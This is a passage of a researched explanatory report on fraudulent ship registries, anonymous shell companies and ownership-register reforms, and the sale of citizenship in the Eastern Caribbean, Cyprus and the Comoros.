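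The way ships identify themselves makes forgery easier. Each large seagoing ship keeps the same IMO number from construction to scrapping. It also broadcasts a nine-digit radio number that changes with the flag, and the first three digits indicate the flag country. Brunila notes that a ship can alter this number or broadcast several from different devices. Someone checking the ship has to compare the broadcast with that country's records, and a country with no registry may have no office to answer the query.

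### How many ships have false flags?

Windward reports that the IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025, 550 at the end of March 2026 and 580 by the time of Windward's second-quarter report. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) gives the IMO's figure for its April meeting as 529. The figures are probably compatible, because the IMO circulated its number before the meeting and the list was growing quickly.

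Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of those 529 ships had no classification society, the private body that inspects a ship's hull and machinery. About two-thirds of the ships therefore had neither a valid flag nor this basic check on their condition.

The list grew by 23% in the first half of 2026, but it isn't clear that the practice grew as fast. Windward also counts tankers on international routes that are broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry. It found 285 at the end of 2025, 290 in the first quarter and 275 in the second. The longer list includes cargo and container ships, and it may also have grown because governments were reporting more cases. But it leaves out any ship whose false claim nobody has noticed.

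Sanctions explain most of the demand, at least among tankers. Windward calculates that about 90% of the tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions. It also estimates that 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian oil trade, or about 267 ships, have false flags. That is close to its entire count of tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags, although the two figures may use slightly different definitions.

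Owners who buy a false flag get very little legal protection. When Djibouti denied having registered the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025, Estonia treated the ship as stateless and detained it. A false flag still has some practical use, because an owner whom the better registries have expelled needs a document to show to crews, agents and oil buyers. Many of these people may not check it, and some may prefer not to know whether it is genuine.

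### The IMO study and the 2026 guidelines

The IMO's Legal Committee set up a study group to examine fraudulent registrations, fraudulent registries and possible ways of preventing them, and received its final report in April 2024. A second group then looked for weaknesses in the system and, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, identified several factors that may contribute to the abuse of IMO identification numbers. In March 2025 the committee decided to write guidelines on ship registration, aiming to finish them in 2027.

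The committee finished early, and IMO (2026) announced on 17 April that it had approved the first international guidelines on the subject. According to the classification society Bureau Veritas, they apply to merchant ships on international voyages. They are meant to help flag states improve their procedures and detect forged documents.

Under the guidelines, a registry should check a ship's IMO number and history, confirm that the previous register has deleted it, and verify its insurance. It should also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the ship, and check the ship against UN and relevant national sanctions. A sanctions check by Gabon's registry would probably have made it harder for the Sovcomflot tankers to move there from Liberia's so quickly. The guidelines also say that governments should supervise any private company that runs their registry.

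But the guidelines are voluntary. The committee's members did not fully agree on the references to national sanctions or on parts of the ownership checks, and they put off writing a single set of rules for both ordinary registration and fraud. The guidelines may be very useful to a government that doesn't know how its registry should work, but they will do much less to change a registry that makes its money by skipping these checks.

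Forgers will ignore the guidelines, but the guidelines could still make it harder for shipowners caught using forged registrations to get a real flag, as they often can now. Germany discovered that the tanker *Range Vale* was falsely claiming to be registered in Zimbabwe, and Zimbabwe told the IMO that a fraudulent entity had issued the certificates. According to ISS, the ship continued to operate, under the flag of Sierra Leone.

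## How do anonymous companies hide their owners, and has reform worked?

When a ship's owner on paper is a shell company with no real business of its own, even the government that chartered the company may not know who really controls it. A company charter is probably one of the cheapest and easiest sovereign rights to buy.

### What a charter gives its buyer

A government that charters a company creates a legal person. The company can own property, hold a bank account, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It takes the nationality of the place that chartered it. Most charters limit liability. If a company collapses owing $1 million, an owner who invested $10,000 normally loses only the $10,000, and the creditors can't take her house.

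A shell company has a legal identity and little else. Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Global Shell Games* that setting one up costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes a few hours or days. They also stress that a large majority of shells serve legitimate purposes, such as holding shares in other companies.

Foreign buyers usually order a company through an agent, which may be a law firm, an accountant or a specialist firm that serves tens of thousands of companies. The agent files the paperwork and pays the government's fee. It may also supply an office address and people to fill the company's official posts.

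The places that sell the most company charters for their size are mostly the expected ones. *Mapping the global geography of shell companies*, by Aliprandi, Busschots and Oliveira, compares the number of registered companies with the number of adults in more than 200 jurisdictions. The British Virgin Islands (BVI) and the Cayman Islands had extremely high ratios. In Europe, Estonia stood out as well as Luxembourg and Cyprus.

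### Nominees and ownership chains

A nominee lends their name to a company that another person controls. A nominee director signs the documents, and a nominee shareholder appears on the register as the owner. This can be lawful, but it lets the real owner keep their name out of the records. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman 2022), a report for the World Bank and the UN's crime office, examines how agents market nominee services and how customers abuse them.

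Owners can also put companies in a chain. Suppose a company in one country owns a building, a company in a second country owns that company, and a trustee in a third country holds the second company's shares. A detective who looks up the building finds only the first company. She then has to ask two foreign governments for help, because she has no powers outside her own country.

A search for a company's owner fails if nobody ever recorded who the owner was. One agent reassured a customer that "no information is taken, so none can be given." In December 2009 a plane searched in Bangkok was carrying North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but there was no information on who controlled the company.

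### An experiment with 7,466 emails

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires countries to ensure their authorities can get accurate and timely information on companies' beneficial owners. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman began their study around 2010, authorities depended almost entirely on the agents for this information. The researchers knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that held beneficial owners' names, so they tested whether agents asked customers for identification.

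Researchers posing as 21 invented consultants sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted a company so that he could pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. Nearly all asked what identity documents the agent would need.

The researchers then varied how risky the consultant appeared. In the baseline email he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked with Muslim charities. Other versions kept the low-risk consultant but mentioned the FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers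 assigned the emails to agents at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the wording.

Two people coded each reply. They counted an agent as fully compliant for requesting a certified copy of a government photo ID, partially compliant for requesting weaker identification, and non-compliant for offering a company without requesting any. Across all versions, 22% of the agents who replied asked for no identification, and 48% were not fully compliant.

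The table gives the main results outside the separate American sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Email | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Warning of FATF penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
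| Offer of extra payment | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

A customer who looked corrupt could get an untraceable company as easily as a Norwegian could. A customer who looked like a terrorist found it harder, but about one email in 18 still produced an offer. Warnings about the FATF made no significant difference. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the rate of outright violations from 11.1% to 7.6%.

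Findley and his co-authors concluded that agents scrutinized riskier customers less, because they asked the corruption-risk customers for certified identification less often. Most of that difference comes from agents who never replied. Among those who did, about 33% asked the corruption-risk customer for certified identification, compared with 34% for the baseline. The researchers' claim that agents can be bribed is also slightly overstated. Offering extra money reduced demands for certified identification, but it did not increase the number of agents willing to sell with no identification at all.

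To check whether the silent agents were turning away suspicious customers, the researchers sent them a message asking only whether they were still in business. Outside the American sample, 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the high-risk emails got fewer replies than the baseline, which suggests that some agents did screen customers by not replying.

### Small havens did better than rich countries

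The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. A higher number means better compliance. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas broke the rule outright. American incorporation services did worse than agents in every other country except Kenya, and 41.5% of all the American agents who replied asked for no identification.

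Given poor countries' results, the cost of enforcement is unlikely to explain the differences between countries. A better explanation is that some governments license company agents and audit their files, while others, including the United States, let anyone sell companies. Several countries that regulate agents had near-perfect records. The havens had probably tightened their rules under pressure from the FATF and the United States, although the United States did not hold its own agents to the same standard.

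Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) reported the same ranking in a peer-reviewed paper, *Anonymous shell companies*. They also found that agents in havens responded to a mention of international law. That makes sense for a small jurisdiction whose income depends on foreign banks accepting its companies.

The experiment has important limits. The researchers never bought a company, so some agents who seemed careless might have asked for a passport before taking payment. They found the agents through Google, which could easily miss discreet firms that work by referral. And a certified passport proves the customer's identity, but he could still be acting for someone else.

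### Did agents improve over the next decade?

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 requests for shell companies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Share of emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---:|---:|
| No ID required | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Some ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
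| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

On this measure, buying an untraceable company had become slightly easier. The paper rightly treats this result with caution, because the second search for agents was more thorough and some firms had left the business, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. More agents also refused outright, which is hard to reconcile with laxer standards. The safest conclusion is that a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement.

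A companion dataset covers secrecy and money-laundering law in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst-scoring countries had better laws on paper than most of the best-scoring countries had in 1990, and the offshore centres had generally overtaken the large economies. Countries with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance between countries. The United States was the clearest case of a country whose agents complied much less than its laws would predict.

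The same researchers also tried to open bank accounts for shell companies, which are much less useful for moving money without them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that banks and other financial firms continued to accept customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. Like the agents, they paid little attention to differences in risk.

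### Who reports and who may look

Governments have increasingly turned to central registers of beneficial owners. In March 2022, the FATF revised Recommendation 24, its standard on companies, to require countries to have a public body that holds ownership information, or another mechanism that gives the authorities equally efficient access. Countries must also have the information verified, to a degree that depends on the risk, and require nominees to disclose that they are nominees. The FATF did not require countries to open their registers to the public.

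| Place, late 2026 | Who must report | Who may look | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies, generally on owners above about 25% | Authorities, banks and similar firms, people with a legitimate interest | Varies by country; a stronger duty on registers is due by July 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Companies, on people who control them or hold over 25% | Anyone | The named person's identity, under a requirement phased in from November 2025 |
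| United States (federal) | Foreign companies registered in a state, on their non-American owners | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent | Very little, though a deliberately false report is an offence |
| British Virgin Islands | Companies and limited partnerships, on owners of 10% or more, with exemptions | Authorities, and approved applicants for owners of 25% or more | Licensed agents must check their customers |

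#### The European Union

EU law once gave any member of the public access to the registers. In November 2022, in *WM and Sovim*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that rule because it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data.

The replacement rules, which countries had to adopt by 10 July 2026, give access to ownership registers to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering. Journalists, campaign groups, academics and people about to do business with a company qualify automatically, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. In Ireland, applicants previously had to show that the company was connected to a convicted money launderer or to assets in a high-risk country, so a journalist needed to know most of the story before getting access. Under the new Irish rules, successful applicants get a certificate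 that lasts three years, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Update September 2026* (2026).

The legal right to search an ownership register may be of little use in some countries. In Cyprus the registrar had published no way for people with a legitimate interest to search the register, according to Legal 500's *Cyprus UBO Register 2026* (2026), and the administrative fine for failing to file is capped at €5,000. A wealthy owner could choose to pay the fine and stay hidden, although criminal liability is separate. Malta has gone further on nominees and now requires companies to disclose nominee shareholder arrangements, according to Grant Thornton's *Changes To Malta's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Framework*.

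#### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, overriding a veto by President Trump. From 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against American companies and then exempted them. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent.

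The remaining reporting duty covers only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, and they don't have to name their American owners. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, the states now suing the Treasury calculate that the number of reporting companies fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. The states also argue that a foreign company can avoid the remaining duty by doing its American business through a US subsidiary.

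The Treasury argues that the law cost honest small businesses billions of dollars a year and gave investigators little of value. Two local prosecutors, who filed their own suit in November 2026, counter that nobody knows in advance which companies will matter. Without the reports, investigators have to subpoena one bank after another, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. American companies had already filed about 15 million reports, which FinCEN plans to delete by February 2027.

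The Corporate Transparency Act itself is still in force. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025 and that the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on 5 October 2026. If the states win, reporting could return.

American banks still have to identify the people behind companies that open accounts, but FinCEN relaxed that duty too in February 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a bank no longer has to repeat the check each time a company opens another account, unless it has reason to doubt the earlier information or its own risk procedures require it.

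#### The British territories

The BVI opened its register to legitimate-interest applicants on 1 April 2026. An applicant pays $75 and can learn an owner's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and type of control. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Legitimate Interest Access Regime For BVI Beneficial Ownership Information* explains that the registrar first notifies the company's agent, who has five days to object. A journalist therefore can't request this information without alerting the agent, and probably the owner.

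Someone with a 15% stake must be on the register, but applicants can see only owners with 25% or more. Four partners with 24% each would all stay hidden unless one controlled the company in some other way. Some companies whose shares are held by a regulated trustee don't have to file ownership information with the registrar, though they must keep it themselves, according to *BVI Beneficial Ownership Reporting Reminder* (Gagie, 2025).

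Britain wants the territories to open their registers fully but has accepted access for people with a legitimate interest as a step towards that. By June 2026 only three of the fourteen overseas territories had public registers. Margaret Hodge, the prime minister's anti-corruption champion, warned that Britain might legislate to force the rest to open theirs, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news outlet relaying the Financial Times. In November a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that she expected concrete progress on direct access for British investigators before a summit in 2027, according to UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands* (2026).

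Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which are Crown Dependencies and not overseas territories, have moved more slowly. By mid-2026, all three had got no further than consulting on wider access to ownership information, according to Mondaq's *Isle Of Man Consults On 'Legitimate Interest' Access To Beneficial Ownership Information*.

### An open register can still be wrong

Jersey's closed register may well be more useful to a detective than Britain's open one. Jersey's agents had a clean record in the first experiment, although the public still can't search the register. Britain opened its register to everyone but for years checked almost nothing in it. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

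Identity checks should remove the joke entries from the British register. They will do less to stop nominees, because a real person with a real passport can falsely claim to own a company. Registers are also designed for ownership chains that end with a human, which could become a problem if software ever controls companies.

The best evidence on concealment is also out of date. The second round of emails ended in 2021, before the FATF's revision, the new EU access rules and the BVI's legitimate-interest scheme. It measured whether agents asked for documents, so it would have missed any benefit from registers in which owners declare themselves without verification. Findley and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the problem is their test or such registers.

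In the first experiment, agents in small, closely supervised jurisdictions did ask for identification, so a government that licenses agents and inspects their files can probably make anonymous companies much harder to buy. But a customer turned away in Jersey can still try Wyoming, and the American rollback has made that more attractive. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* (2026) describes the trend as turning against Britain's campaign for open ownership.

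### The case for privacy

Most company owners have done nothing wrong, and a public register lets kidnappers and blackmailers, as well as reporters, see what they own. The British Virgin Islands lets owners apply for an exemption if they reasonably fear fraud, kidnapping, extortion or harassment.

Since July 2026, anyone who pays £55 can see who benefits from a trust behind an overseas company that owns British land. Trustees fear this will lead relatives to discover that they are possible beneficiaries and start disputes, according to Mondaq's *UK Register Of Overseas Entities*.

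Supporters of open registers reply that officials miss a great deal. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) cites the role of journalists and campaigners in exposing crime. A public register also lets them search for patterns across thousands of companies, which they can't do if they must request each company's records separately.

Privacy is a fairly strong argument against publishing every owner's details, especially for small family businesses, but a much weaker one against collecting and checking them, because a government can do both without publishing anything. FinCEN cited privacy among its reasons for exempting American companies, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, but its database had never been open to the public.

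## Who buys citizenship, and how well are buyers checked?

Citizenship buyers have to give the government a name, a photograph and an account of where their money came from, while shell company owners can often stay anonymous. Other countries have a stake in how carefully the government checks what buyers submit, because they mostly use their passports at foreign borders.

Turkey has more buyers, but the evidence is better for the five Eastern Caribbean programmes, run by Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Lucia. The European Commission's *Eighth Report under the Visa Suspension Mechanism* (2025) estimates that they have issued around 107,000 passports. They received 13,113 applications in 2023 and 10,573 in 2024. Business Standard's *EU pushes Caribbean nations to end Golden Passport schemes* reports that Antigua, Dominica and Saint Kitts have since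 announced, under EU pressure, that they will end their programmes by January 2030.

### From application to passport

The European Commission's *Citizenship by investment programs (CBIPs)* (2025), a set of slides for EU visa officials, describes the usual procedure. A licensed marketing agent finds the customer, often in their home country. An authorised local agent then submits the application to the government's citizenship unit.

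The application then goes through three sets of checks. Banks check where the money came from. A private international due-diligence firm investigates the applicant's identity, security record and reputation. The Joint Regional Communications Centre, a regional security agency, checks for security and immigration risks. The unit then approves or rejects the application, and a minister makes the final decision on citizenship.

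Applicants generally pay for the background checks at the start and make the main payment only after approval in principle. They then receive a certificate of citizenship, which they use to get a passport. The head of Grenada's agency said straightforward applications take six to eight months (Bede, 2026, *Second Citizenship, Global Mobility Take Centre Stage at Investment Migration Event*). Only Antigua requires buyers to visit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *E.U. tells Caribbean nations*.

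Most of those involved make more money if the application succeeds. An agent usually earns a commission on successful sales, and the government gets the main payment only if it approves the application. The due-diligence firm is a partial exception, since it can charge for its work either way. But its investigators may find little information when an applicant comes from a country at war, or one whose police won't answer questions from a foreign company.

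### What a passport costs

The Caribbean programmes used to compete on price. Before 2024, a single applicant could become a citizen of Dominica or Saint Lucia by donating $100,000. The Ritz Herald's *Post-EU, the Caribbean Is the Credible Established Route for Citizenship Programmes* reports that the five governments then agreed on a minimum donation of $200,000, which took effect on 1 July 2024. After the agreement, the standard donation for a single applicant ranged from $200,000 in Dominica to $250,000 in Saint Kitts, before fees.

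A buyer can often invest in an approved property development instead of donating. Grenada lets these buyers sell the property after a set period and remain citizens.

The Pacific programmes have been cheaper. Vanuatu, which lost visa-free access to the EU in 2024, has charged about $130,000 for a single applicant. Nauru opened a new programme in 2025 at about $105,000. Botswana and Tonga may also enter the market. According to IMI Daily's *5 Investment Migration Cliffhangers That Could Define 2026*, Botswana planned to charge $75,000 to $90,000, and Tonga's prime minister proposed $190,000.

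A price floor is hard to enforce when private developers do some of the selling, because a developer can quietly return part of the money to the buyer. Byron (2025) reports in *Caribbean Five to Reopen CBI Files* that Saint Kitts ordered 15 citizens who had paid less than the minimum to make up the difference. It also asked more than 80 others to prove that they had paid in full. Those who didn't comply risked losing their citizenship.

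### Who buys, and why

The typical buyer is a rich person whose passport allows limited visa-free travel. In *The Golden Passport* (2023), the sociologist Kristin Surak writes that demand comes largely from people who have made money in countries with unreliable or authoritarian governments. They want easier travel and somewhere to go if things get worse at home. Few intend to live in the country whose citizenship they buy.

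The Commission's figures on applicants fit this description fairly well. In 2024, Dominica's largest groups of applicants were Iranians (967) and Syrians (629). Grenada had 1,759 Russian applicants in 2023, more than ten times as many as from any other country.

Visa-free travel to Europe is less likely to be the motive for Americans, who already have it. The Straits Times' *EU pressure on Antigua's 'golden passport' trade threatens budget cushion* reports that Americans were still the third-largest group of buyers in Antigua in 2024, and that Surak says American demand has grown since 2020. Jean-François Harvey, a lawyer whose firm serves more than 100 clients seeking Caribbean citizenship each year, told the Washington Post that the vast majority want it for estate and tax planning and for safety. Grenadian citizens can also apply for an American investor visa that is closed to citizens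 of China.

A person who buys a passport as insurance may not use it for years. Foreign governments worry about buyers who need a new nationality to get past a border check, and these may be a small minority. A new nationality is especially useful to them if the seller also lets them change their name, because a border officer who searches for the new name could miss a warrant or an entry ban issued under the old one. The Commission lists name changes among the features that make these programmes riskier.

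### How much the sellers depend on the money

Dominica's programme was worth 39.8% of GDP in 2024, according to the Commission, compared with 14% in Grenada, 8% in Saint Lucia, 5.4% in Saint Kitts and 2.3% in Antigua. Dominica issued 9,586 passports through its programme that year, roughly one for every seven residents.

Government revenue from the five programmes averaged about 6.5% of GDP between 2019 and 2023, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) data cited by Business Standard, and made up nearly a third of the five governments' revenue, excluding grants, in 2023. A 2025 IMF paper puts total inflows in 2023 at about a fifth of GDP across the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union, even though three of its eight members sell no passports. That share is much higher than 6.5%, probably because it includes money that buyers put into hotels and other private projects.

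The income is also volatile. Grenada's fell 70% in one year, from EC$553.7 million (about US$205 million) in 2024 to EC$165.9 million in 2025, according to Times Caribbean's *Grenada Pushes for CBI Extension Until 2032* (2026). A government that has already committed the money to a hospital or an airport will find it hard to reject applicants in a bad year.

### What the rejection rates show

The Commission sees low rejection rates and short processing times as reason to doubt the checks. Its December 2025 report gave the rejection rates for Antigua, Saint Lucia and Dominica as examples. Its June slides had also covered Grenada and Saint Kitts, where the rates look very different.

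| Programme | Applications, 2024 | Rejections, 2024 | Rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 1,733 | 30 | 1.7% |
| Saint Lucia | 4,304 | 227 | 5.3% |
| Dominica | 3,893 | 255 | 6.5% |
| Grenada | 420 | 93 | 22.1% |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 223 | 98 | 43.9% |

The 25-fold gap between the rejection rates of Saint Kitts and Antigua is an unreliable measure of how much stricter Saint Kitts is. Each rate divides one year's rejections by the same year's applications, but a government often decides on an application the year after it arrives. New applications to Saint Kitts had collapsed by 2024, yet it issued 6,437 passports that year, so it was clearly still working through older cases. From 2015 to 2023, it rejected 739 of 19,655 applications, or 3.8%. By the table's method, Saint Lucia's rejection rate for the first four months of 2025 would be 126%, because it received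 120 applications and rejected 151.

The same problem can make a rate too low, because when applications rise quickly, many will still be undecided at the end of the year. That could easily have happened in Saint Lucia, which received more than half as many applications in 2024 as in the previous nine years combined.

Even a correctly calculated rejection rate would be hard to interpret. Someone with a criminal record may never apply if he expects to fail, and a careful agent will turn him away to protect her licence. Others withdraw their applications when the questions become difficult. A 2% rejection rate could therefore mean that agents screen applicants well, or that the programme approves almost anyone who can pay.

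To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how many customers the agents turned away, how many applicants withdrew, and how many approved buyers later turned out to be criminals. An independent audit of a random sample of approved files would be even better. Industry rankings are a poor substitute. Saint Kitts got a perfect score for due diligence in the 2026 CBI Index, but Gulf News' *CBI Index 2026* notes that the index assesses the safeguards programmes have set up and does not verify individual decisions.

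### Cyprus

Cyprus sold a much more valuable citizenship than any Caribbean state, because Cypriot citizens can live and work anywhere in the EU. Buyers usually had to invest at least €2 million, mostly in property. In August 2020 Al Jazeera used leaked files from the programme to show that buyers included people with criminal convictions and people under investigation.

Two months later it released undercover footage recorded by its reporters, who posed as representatives of a Chinese businessman convicted of money laundering. The speaker of the Cypriot parliament appeared to offer them his support. He and another member of parliament, a property developer, resigned but denied wrongdoing. Cyprus closed the programme on 1 November 2020.

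An official inquiry led by Myron Nicolatos, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported in 2021 that Cyprus had granted citizenship to 6,779 people through the programme since 2007. It found that 53% of the grants were unlawful.

Many of the unlawful grants went to investors' relatives, whom the cabinet had naturalised without a proper legal basis. These relatives may have done nothing wrong, so that figure does not mean that half of the buyers were criminals. But the inquiry also found that ministers had approved investors who did not meet the programme's conditions, so the checks failed even when officials had the relevant facts.

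Since the passports were genuine, it took a leak of the programme's files for journalists to uncover the problem.

### The Comoros

The Comoros sold nationality in bulk to the government of the United Arab Emirates, which had a large population of stateless residents known as *bidoon*, from the Arabic for "without". Many descended from families who had never registered as citizens when the country was founded. The Emirati government wanted the *bidoon* to have papers but did not want to naturalise them.

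After the Comoros passed a law on economic citizenship in 2008, the United Arab Emirates paid the country to supply passports, as the journalist Atossa Araxia Abrahamian recounts in *The Cosmopolites* (2015). The businessman Bashar Kiwan brokered the deal and promised that the money would pay for roads, ports and other projects on the islands. Tens of thousands of people became Comorian citizens, though most had never been to the Comoros.

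A Comorian passport could leave a *bidoon* worse off than having none. A stateless person is hard to deport because no country has to take him in, while a foreign citizen can lose his residence permit and be sent away. In 2012 the Emirates detained Ahmed Abdulkhaleq, a *bidoon* activist who had recently received a Comorian passport, and then expelled him to Thailand. The Emirates was the real buyer of these citizenships, and the people who received them had little choice.

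In the Comoros, a parliamentary inquiry reported in 2018 that much of the money from the country's citizenship scheme was missing and that people had sold passports outside it. Reuters reported that year that some of these passports went to Iranians in shipping and oil. In 2022 a Comorian court sentenced a former president, Ahmed Abdallah Sambi, to life in prison for high treason over the scheme. He denied wrongdoing.

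### Does citizenship need a genuine link?

Critics often argue that citizenship without a real connection to the country is not legally valid. They mainly cite *Nottebohm*, a 1955 decision of the International Court of Justice.

Friedrich Nottebohm was a German citizen who had run a business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a few weeks after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of Liechtenstein. The government waived its usual requirement of three years' residence, and he paid fees and agreed to pay an annual tax. He then went back to Guatemala. In 1943, Guatemala arrested him as an enemy alien and handed him over to the United States, which interned him. Guatemala later confiscated his property, and Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf.

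The court rejected the claim by eleven votes to three. It described nationality as "a legal bond having as its basis a social fact of attachment", and found that Nottebohm had almost no attachment to Liechtenstein. Guatemala therefore did not have to accept Liechtenstein's right to protect him.

The ruling is narrower than critics suggest. The judges decided only whether Liechtenstein could bring a claim on Nottebohm's behalf against a country where he had lived for most of his adult life. They did not say that he had never become a citizen of Liechtenstein, or that all other states could ignore his passport. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, declined to treat a genuine link as a general requirement for a state to protect its citizens. The position on ships has been similar since the *Saiga* ruling.

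*Nottebohm* could still be a problem for someone who buys a passport as insurance against his own government. A Chinese businessman who becomes Grenadian but goes on living in Shanghai should not expect Grenada to recover his factory if China seizes it. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Grenada would have little reason to press a claim.

EU law has become much stricter. Malta sold citizenship for a main payment of €600,000 after three years of legal residence, or €750,000 after one, and buyers did not have to spend most of that time in the country. The European Commission took Malta to the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2024, Advocate General Anthony Collins advised the court to dismiss the case because the Commission had not shown that EU law required a genuine link between a country and the people it makes citizens.

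The judges disagreed with him in April 2025. They held that a member state breaks EU law if it grants nationality essentially in exchange for predetermined payments or investments. They reasoned that member states have to trust one another's decisions about who becomes a citizen, because someone who becomes Maltese also becomes an EU citizen and can settle in Germany or Spain without asking either government.

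This reasoning does not apply directly to Dominica, which is outside the EU and whose passport gives no right to live in Germany. But the Commission also cites the lack of a genuine link when it argues against the Caribbean programmes, and it expects countries applying to join the EU to abolish theirs. The Malta ruling has therefore affected sellers outside the court's jurisdiction, mainly because they want something from the EU.

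### The programmes' defence

The Caribbean governments' best argument for selling citizenship is economic. At a meeting in July 2026, their leaders said the income had paid for housing, health care, education and disaster recovery, and had reduced their dependence on unsustainable borrowing, according to Writeups 24's *OECS Heads of Government agree on unified response to EU CBI concerns* (2026). This is a serious argument for islands where one hurricane can destroy more than a year's output, but it is a stronger case for giving them time and aid to replace the income than for selling passports indefinitely.

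They also complain of double standards. Didacus Jules, who heads the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, argues that more than half of the world's states offer residence or citizenship through investment. That figure combines citizenship with residence permits, which usually give their holders fewer rights and are easier to withdraw. But several EU countries sell residence permits that can lead to citizenship, so the difference is partly how long citizenship takes.

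The governments can also point to real reforms. In early 2023 they agreed with the United States on six principles, listed in Mondaq's *Why CBI Applications Face Greater Rejection Risk In 2027*. These include interviewing every applicant, auditing the programmes, recovering revoked passports and suspending applications from Russians and Belarusians. Another is that an applicant rejected by one country should not be able to get citizenship from its neighbour. In February 2026 the US Treasury's FinCEN withdrew its 2014 warning about Saint Kitts's programme, without explaining the decision in detail.

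The Commission accepts that the checks have improved but still thinks they are inadequate, partly because applicants can do their interviews online, without a proper biometric check. Its more basic objection is that a Caribbean government should not be doing Europe's vetting. A Syrian who buys a Dominican passport has to satisfy Dominica, which profits from approving him, instead of the European consulate that would otherwise decide on his visa. Better checks would reduce the risk but would not remove this conflict of interest.

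### The regional regulator

The most ambitious reform is a shared regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (ECCIRA). In September 2025, the five governments signed an agreement to create it, and all of them have since passed the agreement into law.

The Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority Agreement Bill, 2025* (2025) sets out how a regulator is supposed to oversee the businesses involved in citizenship sales. Agents, promoters, developers and due-diligence firms need the regulator's approval to operate. Existing firms keep provisional approval for nine months, during which they must reapply. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the regulator false information faces a fine of up to $100,000, a year in prison, or both. Ignoring one of its directives can cost up to $50,000, plus $300 for each further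 day.

These fines are small compared with the $200,000 or more that a single sale brings in, so the threat of losing approval probably matters more. The regulator can also overrule the national citizenship units on enforcement. Once it has acted in a case, a unit needs its permission to act too. That should make it harder for a government to protect a favoured agent with a token penalty.

The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's July 2025 draft *Agreement Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (EC CIRA)* has articles on a shared database of applicants, mandatory interviews, name changes and a ban on processing applicants rejected by another programme. Caribbean Focus reports that the draft also provided for an annual limit on new citizens in each country, based partly on demand and "reputational risk". Such a limit would directly restrict how many passports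 a government could sell to close a budget gap.

Another proposal would require buyers to spend at least 30 days in their new country during the first five years. This would be a very weak link by the standard of *Nottebohm*, but buyers would at least have to meet an official. The rule was not yet in operation when the 2026 CBI Index assessed the programmes.

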